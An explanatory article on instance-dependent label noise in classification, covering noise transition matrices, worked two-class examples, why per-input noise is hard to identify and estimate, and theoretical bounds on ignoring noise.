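# Instance-dependent label noise: why labelling errors that depend on the input are hard to model

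## What label noise is and how it changes the class probabilities

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. In supervised learning, an algorithm fits the classifier to a training set of inputs paired with labels. The simplest theory assumes that every label is right, but real datasets contain labelling errors, known as label noise whatever their cause. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, lists human error, ambiguity, faulty annotation pipelines and sensor failures among the causes.

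ImageNet-1k, the photograph collection most often used to score image classifiers, got its labels from minimally trained crowd workers. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to relabel its validation images from scratch and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Some of the errors are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier". Others required investigation. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder, which looks nearly the same to non-experts. The team confirmed the correction by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

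Labels scraped from the web have a different source of error, because the text near an image may name something other than what the image shows. Clothing1M contains about a million product photographs from online shops, in 14 classes such as T-shirt, hoodie and windbreaker. Its builders gave an image a class label if that was the only one of the 14 class names in the surrounding text. A photograph of a jacket would therefore be labelled "hoodie" if the text mentioned only the hoodie underneath. The survey *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) gives the share of wrong labels as about 38.5%.

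### The two posteriors and the noise matrix

The clean label Y of an input x is its true class, and the noisy label Ỹ is the label recorded in the dataset. Training data usually contain only Ỹ. The clean class posterior η(x) gives the probability of each clean label given x, and the noisy class posterior η̃(x) gives the same probabilities for the noisy label. The Bayes classifier picks the most probable class under η(x), and no other classifier has a lower error rate on clean labels. With two classes, η(x) stands for the probability of the positive class alone, so the Bayes classifier predicts positive when η(x) is above 0.5.

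Ordinary training on noisy labels targets the wrong posterior. Most neural-network classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty of −log p when the model gives probability p to the recorded label. Averaged over the labels that x might receive, the penalty is −Σⱼ η̃ⱼ(x) log pⱼ, which is smallest when each pⱼ equals η̃ⱼ(x). With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, uncorrected training therefore ends at the noisy posterior. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) also finds this. In this ideal case, the damage from label noise depends entirely on how η̃ differs from η.

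The noise transition matrix T(x), or noise matrix for short, connects the two. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that an input x of true class i receives the label j:

Tᵢⱼ(x) = P(Ỹ = j | Y = i, X = x)

Each row adds up to one, and the diagonal holds the chances of a correct label. To get the probability of recording label j at x, go through every class that x might truly belong to, multiply the probability of that class by the chance that it ends up as j, and add:

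η̃ⱼ(x) = Σᵢ P(Ỹ = j | Y = i, X = x) · P(Y = i | X = x) = Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ(x) ηᵢ(x)

In matrix form this is η̃(x) = T(x)ᵀη(x). The transpose is needed only because the rows of T(x) stand for true classes. The formula holds for every noise model below because the derivation does not restrict the noise.

The models differ in what T may depend on. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, describe the three usual models. Symmetric noise has a single error rate δ for the whole dataset and spreads the errors evenly, so with K classes every diagonal entry is 1 − δ and every other entry is δ/(K − 1). Class-conditional noise allows any matrix that is the same for every input, so errors depend only on the true class. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, give the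 example of annotators who call wolves "huskies" at a roughly constant rate, whatever the background or camera angle.

Instance-dependent noise drops that restriction, so the matrix can vary with the input as well as the class. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a blurry X-ray, which is easier to mislabel than a sharp one. Islam and colleagues create such inputs deliberately. They lower the contrast of a dog photograph until little remains but a silhouette that could pass for a black cat, or add speckle to a handwritten 4 until the gap at the top closes and it resembles a 9. The wolf example is not clear-cut, because people would presumably mislabel a wolf photographed on a sofa more often than one in a pack. Class-conditional noise is best treated as an approximation that averages over such differences.

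### Two classes, with numbers

In the two-class case the whole matrix comes down to two flip probabilities. Let ρ₊(x) be the chance that a true positive at x gets a negative label, and ρ₋(x) the chance that a true negative gets a positive one. The general formula becomes

η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₊(x)) η(x) + ρ₋(x) (1 − η(x))

which is Lemma 1 of Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. A positive label can come from a true positive that kept its label or from a true negative that lost it, and the two terms count these cases. Regrouping gives

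η̃(x) = ρ₋(x) + (1 − ρ₊(x) − ρ₋(x)) η(x)

For fixed flip probabilities, η̃ plotted against η is a straight line. The standard assumption is that ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) is below 1, which makes the line slope upwards. If the sum were 1 at some input, η̃ would equal ρ₋ there whatever η was, and even unlimited relabelling of that input would give no information about its true class. When the sum is below 1, the formula can be solved for η, giving η = (η̃ − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋). The clean posterior at x can therefore be recovered from the noisy one if both flip probabilities there are known, but a single noisy label per input is not enough to determine them.

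With class-conditional noise at ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1, the noisy posterior is η̃ = 0.1 + 0.6η at every input. It ranges from 0.1 to 0.7, and the difference between any two inputs' posteriors shrinks to 60% of its original size, but the order of the inputs does not change. A noisy posterior of 0.5 corresponds to a clean one of about 0.67, so a classifier that ignores the noise and keeps the threshold at 0.5 predicts "negative" for every input with η between 0.5 and 0.67, and is wrong more often than right on them. Moving the threshold to 0.4 restores the Bayes decision everywhere, because a clean posterior of 0.5 corresponds to η̃ = 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4.

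Menon and colleagues show that a matching threshold exists for any flip probabilities. The clean posterior exceeds 0.5 exactly when

η̃(x) > (1 − ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x)) / 2

With instance-dependent noise, the right-hand side varies with the input. For example, input a is more likely positive than negative, but labellers mark 40% of the true positives like it as negative. Input b is more likely negative, but labellers mark 30% of the true negatives like it as positive.

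| Input | η | ρ₊ | ρ₋ | η̃ | Threshold on η̃ that matches η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.40 | 0.35 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.60 |

A classifier that has learned η̃ perfectly and uses a threshold of 0.5 misclassifies both inputs, labelling a as negative and b as positive. It also ranks b above a, the reverse of the clean order, so no single threshold classifies both correctly. The threshold must be below 0.40 to label a as positive and at least 0.54 to label b as negative. More data of the same kind would not help, since 0.40 and 0.54 are the exact noisy posteriors, free of sampling error. These errors occur even though all four flip probabilities are well under one half.

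Menon and colleagues write the gap between two noisy posteriors as the clean gap, scaled down, plus a term for the change in flip probabilities. For a and b, the clean gap of 0.2 contributes 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the differences in flip probabilities contribute −0.26, so the noisy gap is −0.14, which matches 0.40 − 0.54. Under class-conditional noise the second term is zero, so the noisy posteriors always keep the order of the clean ones.

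Some instance-dependent noise also preserves the order. In boundary-consistent noise, the flip probabilities depend on the input through a score that ranks inputs as η does, and they are highest near η = 0.5 and decrease on both sides. This plausibly describes human labellers, who make the most mistakes on hard cases. Boundary consistency alone does not guarantee that the order is preserved, but Menon and colleagues prove that it is if the difference ρ₊ − ρ₋ also never rises as the score rises. Inputs a and b violate that condition because the difference rises from −0.2 at b to +0.3 at a, which has the higher η.

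### Two meanings of "instance-dependent"

Authors use "instance-dependent" differently. Islam et al., Feng et al. and Zhu et al. use it broadly, for noise that may depend on both the input and its true class. Menon et al. call that "instance- and label-dependent" and keep "instance-dependent" for a narrower case, in which the flip probability varies with the input but is the same for both classes, so that ρ₊(x) = ρ₋(x) = f(x), with f(x) below one half. A less confusing name for the narrower case is "purely instance-dependent noise".

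The difference decides whether some well-known results apply. With equal flip probabilities, the two-class formula becomes

η̃(x) − ½ = (1 − 2f(x)) (η(x) − ½)

The factor 1 − 2f(x) is positive, so η̃ is on the same side of one half as η at every input, however much f varies. Instance-dependent noise in the narrow sense therefore leaves the Bayes classifier unchanged, but instance-dependent noise in the broad sense can change it, as inputs a and b show.

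Even purely instance-dependent noise can change the order of inputs ranked by class probability. Menon and colleagues give the case f(x) = η(x)/2, where η̃ = η(1.5 − η). An input with η = 0.75 then has a noisy posterior of about 0.56, and one with η = 0.9 has 0.54. Both stay above one half, but their order is reversed. The guarantee also holds only for the threshold of one half. If someone wants to act whenever η exceeds 0.2, perhaps because missing a disease is worse than a false alarm, they need a threshold on η̃ that depends on f(x).

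Learning theory has two versions of the narrow case, called Massart noise and Tsybakov noise. In Diochnos's account, each input has one certain true class and a flip rate that depends on the input alone. Massart noise caps that rate at a fixed bound below one half for all inputs. Tsybakov noise lets the rate come arbitrarily close to one half but limits how often this happens. The probability of drawing an input with a flip rate of at least ½ − t is at most A·t^(α/(1−α)), for constants A > 0 and α between 0 and 1. An input whose flip rate is near one half has a noisy posterior near one half, so the condition keeps most of the data away from the noisy decision boundary. Zhu and colleagues apply a very similar inequality, also under Tsybakov's name, to the clean posterior, where it limits how many inputs are hard to classify even without labelling errors.

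### Labelling error and real ambiguity

An input can have a clean posterior strictly between 0 and 1 because its features do not determine its class. Even a perfect labelling process would give mixed labels to such inputs. Menon and colleagues allow for this and use "noise" only for the uncertainty that labelling adds.

Whether noise changes the best decision also depends on how ambiguous the input is. If x certainly belongs to one class and the correct label is still the one it is most likely to receive, η̃(x) peaks at the true class and the best decision stays the same. Feng and colleagues point out that most earlier theory assumed this certainty, and so left out the inputs where noise changes the decision. If input a were certainly positive, with the same ρ₊ of 0.4, its noisy posterior would be 0.6 and the usual threshold would classify it correctly. It is misclassified because its clean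 posterior is only 0.6, which is low enough for a moderate flip rate to change the decision.

In real datasets the two are hard to distinguish. Volkov and colleagues found that 33.3% of ImageNet's validation images fit more than one class. One image labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. The label is correct, but "desk" would be too. According to Volkov and colleagues, the choice of label usually came from the search query that retrieved the image.

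A classifier's failures do not separate hard images from mislabelled ones either. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used the same relabelling and found that 11.1% of labels were wrong, after setting aside images the annotators were unsure about. Among the images that all 66 of his supervised classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. The 61% does not prove that crowd workers err more on difficult pictures, because a wrong label makes a model fail the test even when its answer is right.

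The clean label is partly a matter of judgement. Guo compared this relabelling with an earlier one, and the two agreed on only 86% of the images about whether the original label was right.

Researchers disagree about how to handle noisy labels. Some train on them unchanged, because some kinds of noise do not change the best decision. Others assume class-conditional noise and fit one matrix to the whole dataset. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) describes this assumption as standard, and as effective in practice even where the noise may vary between inputs. A third group estimates a separate matrix for each input, which requires extra assumptions. A fourth argues that the missing information has to come from more labels, such as the three per image that crowd workers gave for CIFAR-10N, a relabelled set of small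 photographs. The last group uses no noise matrix and tries to find the wrong labels, often by trusting the examples that a model fits early or easily.

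## Why the noise at a single input is hard to estimate

T(x) is hard to recover from noisy labels for two independent reasons. Different noise matrices can produce exactly the same distribution of labels, so even infinite data may not determine T(x). Real datasets are also finite and usually have only one label per input, which is very little evidence about a probability.

### Different noise, identical labels

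*Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) illustrates the first obstacle with an input whose noisy posterior is 0.7. Even if this number is known exactly, it has more than one explanation. The input could be certainly positive, with 30% of the labels for such inputs flipped. Alternatively, η could be 0.7, with ρ₊ = 0.1 and ρ₋ ≈ 0.233, because 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.233 × 0.3 ≈ 0.7. Both explanations produce the same distribution of labels, so no statistical test on the labels can tell them apart.

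Positive is the better prediction in both cases, but other explanations of the same 0.7 reverse it:

| Explanation | η | ρ₊ | ρ₋ | η̃ | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain positive, 30% flips | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | positive |
| Ambiguous input, some noise | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.233 | 0.7 | positive |
| Ambiguous input, perfect labelling | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | positive |
| Probable negative, many false positives | 0.45 | 0 | 0.455 | 0.7 | negative |

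The flip probabilities in every row add up to less than 1, so the standard assumption about them allows all of these cases.

The same thing happens with any number of classes, as *Dual T* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) shows by factoring the noise matrix. If T(x) is the product A·T′ of two valid noise matrices, then T(x)ᵀη(x) equals T′ᵀ(Aᵀη(x)). A noise matrix T′ and a clean posterior Aᵀη(x) therefore fit the data equally well, but they treat part of the labelling error as real ambiguity. In the extreme case, T′ is the identity matrix, which implies that the labelling is perfect and all the disagreement is ambiguity, as in the third row of the table. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2021) points out that training can end at this solution. A network that learns its noise matrix and classifier together can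 set the matrix to the identity and predict the noisy posterior, with a loss as low as that of the true answer.

With ten classes, the noise at a single input x has to be estimated from nine known values, with 99 unknowns. Each row of T(x) has ten entries that add up to one, so nine are free, and the ten rows have 90 free entries. The clean posterior consists of ten probabilities that also add up to one, so it adds nine more unknowns. The noisy posterior has the same form and supplies the nine known values. Over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the matrices alone have 4.5 million free entries. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (Berthon et al., 2020) compares the two kinds of noise in terms of functions. K² constants specify class-conditional noise for K classes, but instance-dependent noise takes K² functions of the input, and an image can have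 10,000 to a million dimensions.

### What anchor points reveal

Even when inputs share one matrix, their noisy posteriors are not enough to determine it. With ten classes, the noisy posteriors of N inputs provide 9N numbers, but the clean posteriors and the shared matrix together have 9N + 90 unknowns. Estimating the matrix therefore requires a further assumption, usually that every class has an anchor point, an input whose clean class is certain.

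At an anchor point for class i, the clean posterior is 1 for class i and 0 for the others. Only one term of the sum Σₖ Tₖⱼ(x) ηₖ(x) survives, which leaves

η̃ⱼ(x) = Tᵢⱼ(x)

The noisy posterior at an anchor point is therefore a row of the noise matrix. If an image certainly shows a cat and 15% of labellers would call it a dog, the cat row has 0.15 in the dog column. Under class-conditional noise, that row applies to every cat in the dataset. One anchor point per class gives all ten rows, each with nine free entries, and so provides the 90 missing entries. If the matrix is invertible, its inverse then turns any noisy posterior into a clean one.

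With two classes, the anchor points can also be found from the noisy posteriors. In the earlier example with ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1, the noisy posterior was 0.1 + 0.6η. It is highest, at 0.7, for the certain positives and lowest, at 0.1, for the certain negatives, which gives ρ₊ = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1. For more than two classes, Yao and colleagues report that choosing the input with the highest noisy posterior for each class works well in practice but has not been proved correct.

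A weaker condition, irreducibility, is enough for two classes. It requires that neither class's distribution of inputs is a mixture containing a share of the other's. Two overlapping bell curves of equal width satisfy it without any anchor points, because the probability of one class approaches 1 in each tail, although it never reaches 1. The condition fails if every input is at least 10% ambiguous. Suppose the noisy posterior ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The clean posterior could cover the full range from 0 to 1, with 10% of labels flipped in each direction, or the labels could be perfect, with no input more than 90% certain. Irreducibility excludes the second case by assumption. Liu and colleagues did not find an easy extension to more classes, and their version requires all inputs to share a matrix.

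Under instance-dependent noise, an anchor point reveals a row of the transition matrix for that input alone. How often people label one cat a dog does not determine how often they do so for another cat. Anchor points are the clearest examples of their class, so extrapolating from them would probably give error rates that are too low. If labellers make most of their mistakes on hard cases, as boundary-consistent noise assumes, error rates at the anchor points are among the lowest in the dataset.

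Anchor points also become impossible to find from the noisy labels. The first row of the table is an anchor point and the second is not, yet both have a noisy posterior of 0.7. The input with the highest noisy posterior may be one that people rarely mislabel rather than an anchor point.

Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, turn this into a limit on every possible learning method. Their proof uses a world with three inputs: a certain positive, a certain negative and a third input that is ambiguous. The first two are anchor points and behave identically in two versions of the world. The third differs. With one choice of their noise parameter, the versions are:

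- In the first version, the third input has η = 0.625, and 20% of its true positives get a negative label. Its noisy posterior is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.
- In the second version it has η = 0.375, and 20% of its true negatives get a positive label. Its noisy posterior is 0.375 + 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.5.

Every noisy posterior is the same in both versions, so no amount of noisy data can distinguish them. Whichever label a classifier gives the third input, that label is wrong 62.5% of the time in one of the versions, where the Bayes classifier would be wrong 37.5% of the time. The two anchor points do not help, because their flip probabilities are unrelated to those of the third input.

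The general theorem assumes that ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) is at most ρ at every input, for some ρ below 1. For any learning method and any number of noisy examples, some problem within this limit leaves the method's expected error rate at least ρ/16 above that of the Bayes classifier, or 2.5 percentage points when ρ = 0.4. The bound holds even among problems that have anchor points for both classes and few inputs near η = 0.5, the conditions that make class-conditional noise learnable. This is a worst-case result, and human labellers may never produce such noise, but it cannot be ruled out from the noisy labels alone. Ruling it out requires an assumption about how T(x) varies or more labels per input. Liu and colleagues prove that three independent labels per input are enough.

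### One label per input

So far we have assumed that the noisy posterior is known. Liu and colleagues admit in a footnote that this "may appear weird when only one noisy label is sampled", and answer that regression can estimate it. Regression uses labels from other inputs, since a single label of "positive" is consistent with any noisy posterior above zero. Any estimate of the error rate at x also depends on inputs that resemble x.

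Even in favourable conditions the number of such inputs is large. Suppose that someone knows all the clean labels and has a group of dog photographs with the same error rate, 0.2. The natural estimate is the share of wrong labels among n of them, which has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8/n). About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard deviations of the truth. For a margin of 0.05,

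n = 1.96² × 0.16 / 0.05² ≈ 246

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, which is enough for about 20 such groups. About 20 error rates can therefore be estimated for dogs, but a fully general model has a different rate for each of the 5,000 images. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images divided among 100 classes, so each class has 500 images, enough to estimate two error rates.

An overall error rate also only summarises a row. The individual entries are smaller, so estimating them to the same relative precision takes more data. If 2% of the dogs in a group are labelled "horse", estimating that entry to within a quarter of its value, as before, takes about 3,000 dogs. CIFAR-10 has enough images for only one group of that size per class, and with one group per class the noise model is class-conditional again.

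In practice the clean labels are missing as well. Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, avoid needing them by comparing each image's label with those of its two nearest neighbours, as measured by a trained network's internal features. They assume that all three images have the same true class. The three noisy labels can then be treated as three labels for one image, and the frequencies of their patterns of agreement determine the noise transition matrix, as long as the same matrix applies to all the images. When the noise varies between images, they split the dataset into local groups and assume a shared matrix within each.

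Zhu, Song and Liu used 300 groups for CIFAR-10, each made up of an image and its 250 nearest neighbours. The groups overlap, since 300 times 250 is more than the 50,000 training images. With artificial instance-dependent noise in 60% of the labels, test accuracy was 77.4% for the local matrices and 70.7% for a single matrix. At 20% noise the two were nearly equal. On CIFAR-100 they used only five groups of 10,000 neighbours, and the local matrices did slightly worse than the single one at all three noise levels. They attribute this to the size of the matrix, which has 10,000 entries for 100 classes. The CIFAR-100 comparison is weak evidence, because there were only three runs per setting and the gaps were not much larger than the spread between runs, but the result is in the direction we would expect with so many entries to estimate.

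The assumption that neighbours share a class also becomes less accurate as the noise increases. When a network learned its features from clean CIFAR-10 labels, almost every image had the same class as its two nearest neighbours. This was true of about 88% of images when 20% of the training labels were wrong, and just under 80% when 40% were wrong.

Noise is hardest to estimate at inputs with few close neighbours. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, observes that rare examples have too little label information, and that dropping them would make the classifier generalise less well. He recommends collecting several labels for each of them instead.

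### How widely to pool

The calculation above assumed that all 246 dogs had the same error rate. If the rates differ, a wider group has more labels but includes inputs that are less like x. Suppose that someone could rank the 5,000 dogs from easiest to hardest, that the error rate rises evenly from 0 to 0.4 along the ranking, and that the goal is to estimate the rate for the hardest dog. Averaging over the hardest n dogs gives these errors:

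| Dogs in the group | Bias from including easier dogs | 95% margin from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.002 | 0.14 |
| 250 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The smallest group is almost unbiased but could easily be off by 0.1. The largest gives a precise estimate of the class average, 0.2, instead of the error rate at the input. The best size is between 250 and 1,000, but choosing it requires knowing how fast the error rate changes, which is part of what the estimate was meant to find out. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, describe a similar trade-off in choosing a formula for T(x), where a simple formula is easier to fit but further from the true T(x).

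Liu and colleagues give a lower bound on the damage from pooling too widely. Let two groups have noise matrices T₁ and T₂, and let T* be a single estimate that serves for both. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖ measures the distance between two matrices as the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. Then

‖T₁ − T*‖ + ‖T₂ − T*‖ ≥ ‖T₁ − T₂‖ / √2

The ordinary triangle inequality gives a stronger bound, without the √2. Suppose there are two classes, and labels in each class flip at a rate of 10% in one group and 40% in the other. All four entries differ by 0.3, so the matrices are 0.6 apart and the two errors add up to at least 0.6 whatever T* is. Using the average rate of 25% for both groups gives an error of 0.3 for each, which more data would not reduce.

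An incorrect matrix can still lead to correct decisions. In this example the noise is purely instance-dependent, so a threshold of 0.5 remains correct for both groups, but the corrected probabilities are far from the true values. An input with η = 0.9 has a noisy posterior of 0.82 in the low-noise group, and correcting it with the 25% rate gives (0.82 − 0.25)/0.5 = 1.14, which is not a valid probability. In the high-noise group, an input with the same η has a noisy posterior of 0.58, and the correction gives 0.66.

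Using an averaged noise matrix can lead to wrong classifications when the flip probabilities differ between classes as well as between inputs. Inputs a and b in the previous section had noisy posteriors of 0.40 and 0.54, although a was more likely to be positive. Averaging their two noise matrices gives ρ₊ = 0.25 and ρ₋ = 0.2, which puts the threshold at 0.475. Input a is then classified as negative and b as positive, the same two mistakes that occur without correction.

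*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports that methods that estimate a single matrix did much worse under instance-dependent noise than under symmetric noise. Pooling different kinds of noise is a likely cause, but part of the gap may be because symmetric noise is easier for any method.

### Errors in the noisy posterior

Most estimates of a noise matrix start from a neural network's estimate of η̃(x), and such networks are often overconfident. In the example with ρ₊ = 0.3, the true noisy posterior never exceeds 0.7. A network that has memorised the labels of some training inputs may still output 0.99 for one of them. Someone who took that input for an anchor point would conclude that ρ₊ is 0.01. Searching for the highest output makes this error worse, because it tends to select the inputs where the network overestimates most. Zhang and colleagues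 found that networks trained on noisy labels were significantly more overconfident than networks trained on clean ones.

Yao and colleagues found the same pattern in synthetic data, where they knew the true probabilities. With the same number of training examples, estimates of the noisy posterior had clearly larger errors than estimates of the clean posterior. They explain that a network fitting noisy labels has to learn both the class of each input and which labels were flipped. The flips are random, so the network can fit them only by memorising them.

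A network can predict the noisy labels accurately and still estimate their probabilities poorly. With ten classes, it can predict the recorded label correctly while giving it a probability barely above 0.1, even if the true probability is close to 1. *Estimating Noisy Class Posterior with Part-level Labels for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) explains that errors in the estimated noisy posterior also enter the calculation twice, because many methods derive the transition matrix from that posterior and then apply the matrix to it to get the clean posterior.

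Better training might fix overconfidence, but estimating a probability at a single point would still take a lot of data. According to *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(2α+d)), where n is the number of examples, d the number of input dimensions and α a measure of how smoothly the posterior varies. With α = 1 and only ten dimensions, the exponent is −1/12, so halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data, compared with four times as much for a simple count.

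The method proposed there replaces the probability at one point with a count. For each class, it selects a small share γ of the inputs, chosen so that as many as possible carry that class's label, and counts all the labels in the selection. The error is at most a bias term plus a chance term of order 1/√(γn). A smaller γ usually makes the selection purer, which lowers the bias, but leaves fewer labels to count. Selecting 1% of 50,000 images leaves 500 and a chance term of around 0.04. The count estimates the whole dataset's noise only if the noise is class-conditional. If the noise varies between inputs, the count describes only the selected images, which are probably the ones people find easiest to label.

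## The view that the noise can be ignored

Noise-ignorant training fits a classifier to the recorded labels as if they were all correct. It uses no noise matrix, so it avoids the estimation problems described in the previous section. The case for it is that a classifier only has to pick the most likely class, which it can often do even when its probabilities are far off.

### From noisy accuracy to clean accuracy

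Purely instance-dependent noise leaves the Bayes classifier unchanged as long as every flip probability is below one half. But a trained classifier never quite matches the Bayes classifier, so Menon and colleagues also work out what a small error on noisy labels implies about the error on clean ones.

They measure excess error, the error rate above that of the Bayes classifier. At a single input, choosing the less likely class adds |2η(x) − 1| to the error. If η(x) = 0.9, predicting "negative" is wrong 90% of the time instead of 10%, an excess of 0.8. On noisy labels the same choice adds |2η̃(x) − 1|, which is 1 − 2f(x) times the clean figure. Noisy labels therefore understate the cost of a mistake, but never by more than the factor 1 − 2ρmax, where ρmax is the highest flip probability at any input. Averaging over all inputs gives

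clean excess error ≤ noisy excess error / (1 − 2ρmax)

With ρmax = 0.4, a classifier within 1 percentage point of the best possible error on noisy labels is within 5 points of the best on clean labels. As more data bring the excess error on noisy labels towards zero, the excess error on clean labels also approaches zero. Minimising cross-entropy over a rich enough set of classifiers has the same effect as minimising the error rate directly.

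Ignoring the noise can increase the clean error when the family of classifiers is not rich enough. Suppose the inputs lie on a line and the only available classifiers predict "positive" above some cutoff. From left to right there are certain positives (10% of the data), certain negatives (20%) and then certain positives again. The best cutoff is just after the negatives, with an error of 10%. Now let labellers flip 40% of the labels in the negative group and none elsewhere. That cutoff disagrees with 18% of the noisy labels, while predicting "positive" everywhere disagrees with only 12%. Training that ignores the noise picks the second option, and the clean error doubles to 20%. Menon and colleagues quote an earlier theorem that limits the damage for such restricted families. If training minimises the error rate itself on the noisy labels, the clean error is at most the best achievable in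 the family divided by 1 − 2ρmax, where ρmax is the highest flip rate for any input. In this example, ρmax is 40% and the bound is 50%.

Their other main result is about ranking, and it allows the flip probabilities to differ between classes. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that a random positive ranks above a random negative. The result assumes the conditions from the first section that keep the noisy posteriors in the clean order: boundary-consistent noise, with a difference ρ₊ − ρ₋ that never rises with the score that ranks the inputs. Under these conditions, the shortfall in AUC on clean labels is at most the shortfall on noisy labels multiplied by

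[π̃(1 − π̃) / π(1 − π)] · 1/(1 − m)

where π is the share of true positives, π̃ the share of positive labels, and m the largest value of ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x). If 10% of inputs are positive, 20% have positive labels and m = 0.5, the multiplier is about 3.6. Someone who only needs a ranked list can therefore ignore this kind of noise, although turning the list into decisions still requires the right threshold.

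Menon and colleagues used handwritten 6s and 7s to test methods that ignore the noise. They removed the images closest to the boundary between the two digits, so that a straight line could separate the rest perfectly, and flipped labels most often near that boundary. Isotron, an algorithm that fits a linear score and a rising curve from score to probability, reached 95.7% accuracy with 30% of the labels flipped and 80.9% with 45% flipped. Ridge regression, which fits only the linear score, reached 94.5% and 68.7%. Neither method uses the flip probabilities, so methods that ignore the noise can still differ a good deal in accuracy depending on the model they fit.

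### How much signal the noisy labels keep

Human errors usually depend on the class as well as the input, and then the noise can change the best decision at some inputs. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, analyse this general case for any number of classes. They measure how clearly the noisy labels at each input point to the right class. Their measure, relative signal strength, is

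M(x) = minⱼ [maxᵢ η̃ᵢ(x) − η̃ⱼ(x)] / [maxᵢ ηᵢ(x) − ηⱼ(x)]

The denominator is the gap between class j and the most likely class in the clean posterior, and the numerator is the corresponding gap in the noisy posterior. The minimum over j is the ratio for the class whose gap has shrunk most proportionally. A ratio of 0/0 counts as infinite, so a class that leads in both posteriors does not affect the minimum.

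In their three-class example, the clean posterior is (0, 1, 0) and the noisy posterior is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The first class trails the second by 0.3 in the noisy posterior and by 1 in the clean one, a ratio of 0.3. The third class trails the second by 0.5 and 1, a ratio of 0.5. The signal strength is the smaller ratio, 0.3. If the noisy posterior were (0, 0, 1) instead, the signal strength would be 0, because the third class would lead in the noisy posterior despite trailing in the clean one. The signal strength is 0 wherever the annotators' most likely label is wrong.

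With two classes, the measure reduces to the ratio (η̃ − ½)/(η − ½), or zero if the ratio is negative. Under purely instance-dependent noise, the ratio equals 1 − 2f(x). The measure is zero for inputs a and b from the first section because their noisy posteriors fall on the wrong side of one half.

Ordinary measures of distance between probability distributions, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, can rank noisy posteriors differently from signal strength. Zhu and colleagues take a clean posterior of (0.05, 0.7, 0.25) and compare two noisy versions, (0.25, 0.7, 0.05) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). The first is more than ten times as far from the clean posterior by Kullback–Leibler divergence, but its signal strength is slightly higher, at 0.69 against 0.67, because swapping the probabilities of the two less likely classes does little to obscure which class is most likely.

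To get from signal strength to error rates, fix a level κ and let ε be the share of inputs with a signal strength of κ or less. A classifier can lose at most ε in total on those inputs. Everywhere else, any mistake costs at least κ times as much on noisy labels as on clean ones. So for every classifier,

clean excess error ≤ ε + noisy excess error / κ

Menon and colleagues' bound is the special case with two classes, no weak inputs and κ set to 1 − 2ρmax. For the classifier that makes the fewest errors on n noisy training labels, Zhu and colleagues then obtain an expected clean excess error of at most

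ε + Õ((1/κ)·√(V/n))

The Natarajan dimension V measures how rich the family of classifiers is, and Õ hides constants and logarithms. The family must contain the noisy Bayes classifier. They also prove that, for every learning method that sees only noisy labels, some problem with the same ε and κ leaves an excess error of at least

(1 − 1/K)·ε + Ω((1/κ)·√(1/n))

where K is the number of classes. The second term in each bound shrinks with more data, though weak signals slow it down. At κ = 0.3, reaching a given precision takes about 11 times as many examples as at κ = 1.

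The ε term does not shrink with more data. The proof of the lower bound uses a group of inputs, with share ε, whose recorded label is always class 1 whatever the true class is. These labels carry no information, so any guess about the group's true class is right in only one of K equally plausible worlds. With ten classes and ε = 4%, no method can guarantee an excess below 3.6 percentage points, while noise-ignorant training guarantees an excess of at most 4 points plus the shrinking term. Unless more is known about the noise, another method can improve on this guarantee only slightly.

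In these bounds, ε also includes inputs where the most likely noisy label is right by only a small margin, even though enough data would resolve those cases. Zhu and colleagues therefore give a version in which the share of inputs with signal strength up to κ is at most Cκ^α + ε for every κ. Here ε is the share of inputs where the most likely noisy label is wrong, so the irreducible error has a clear meaning. However, the rest of the bound shrinks more slowly, at the rate n^(−α/(2+2α)). With α = 1, halving that part takes 16 times as much data.

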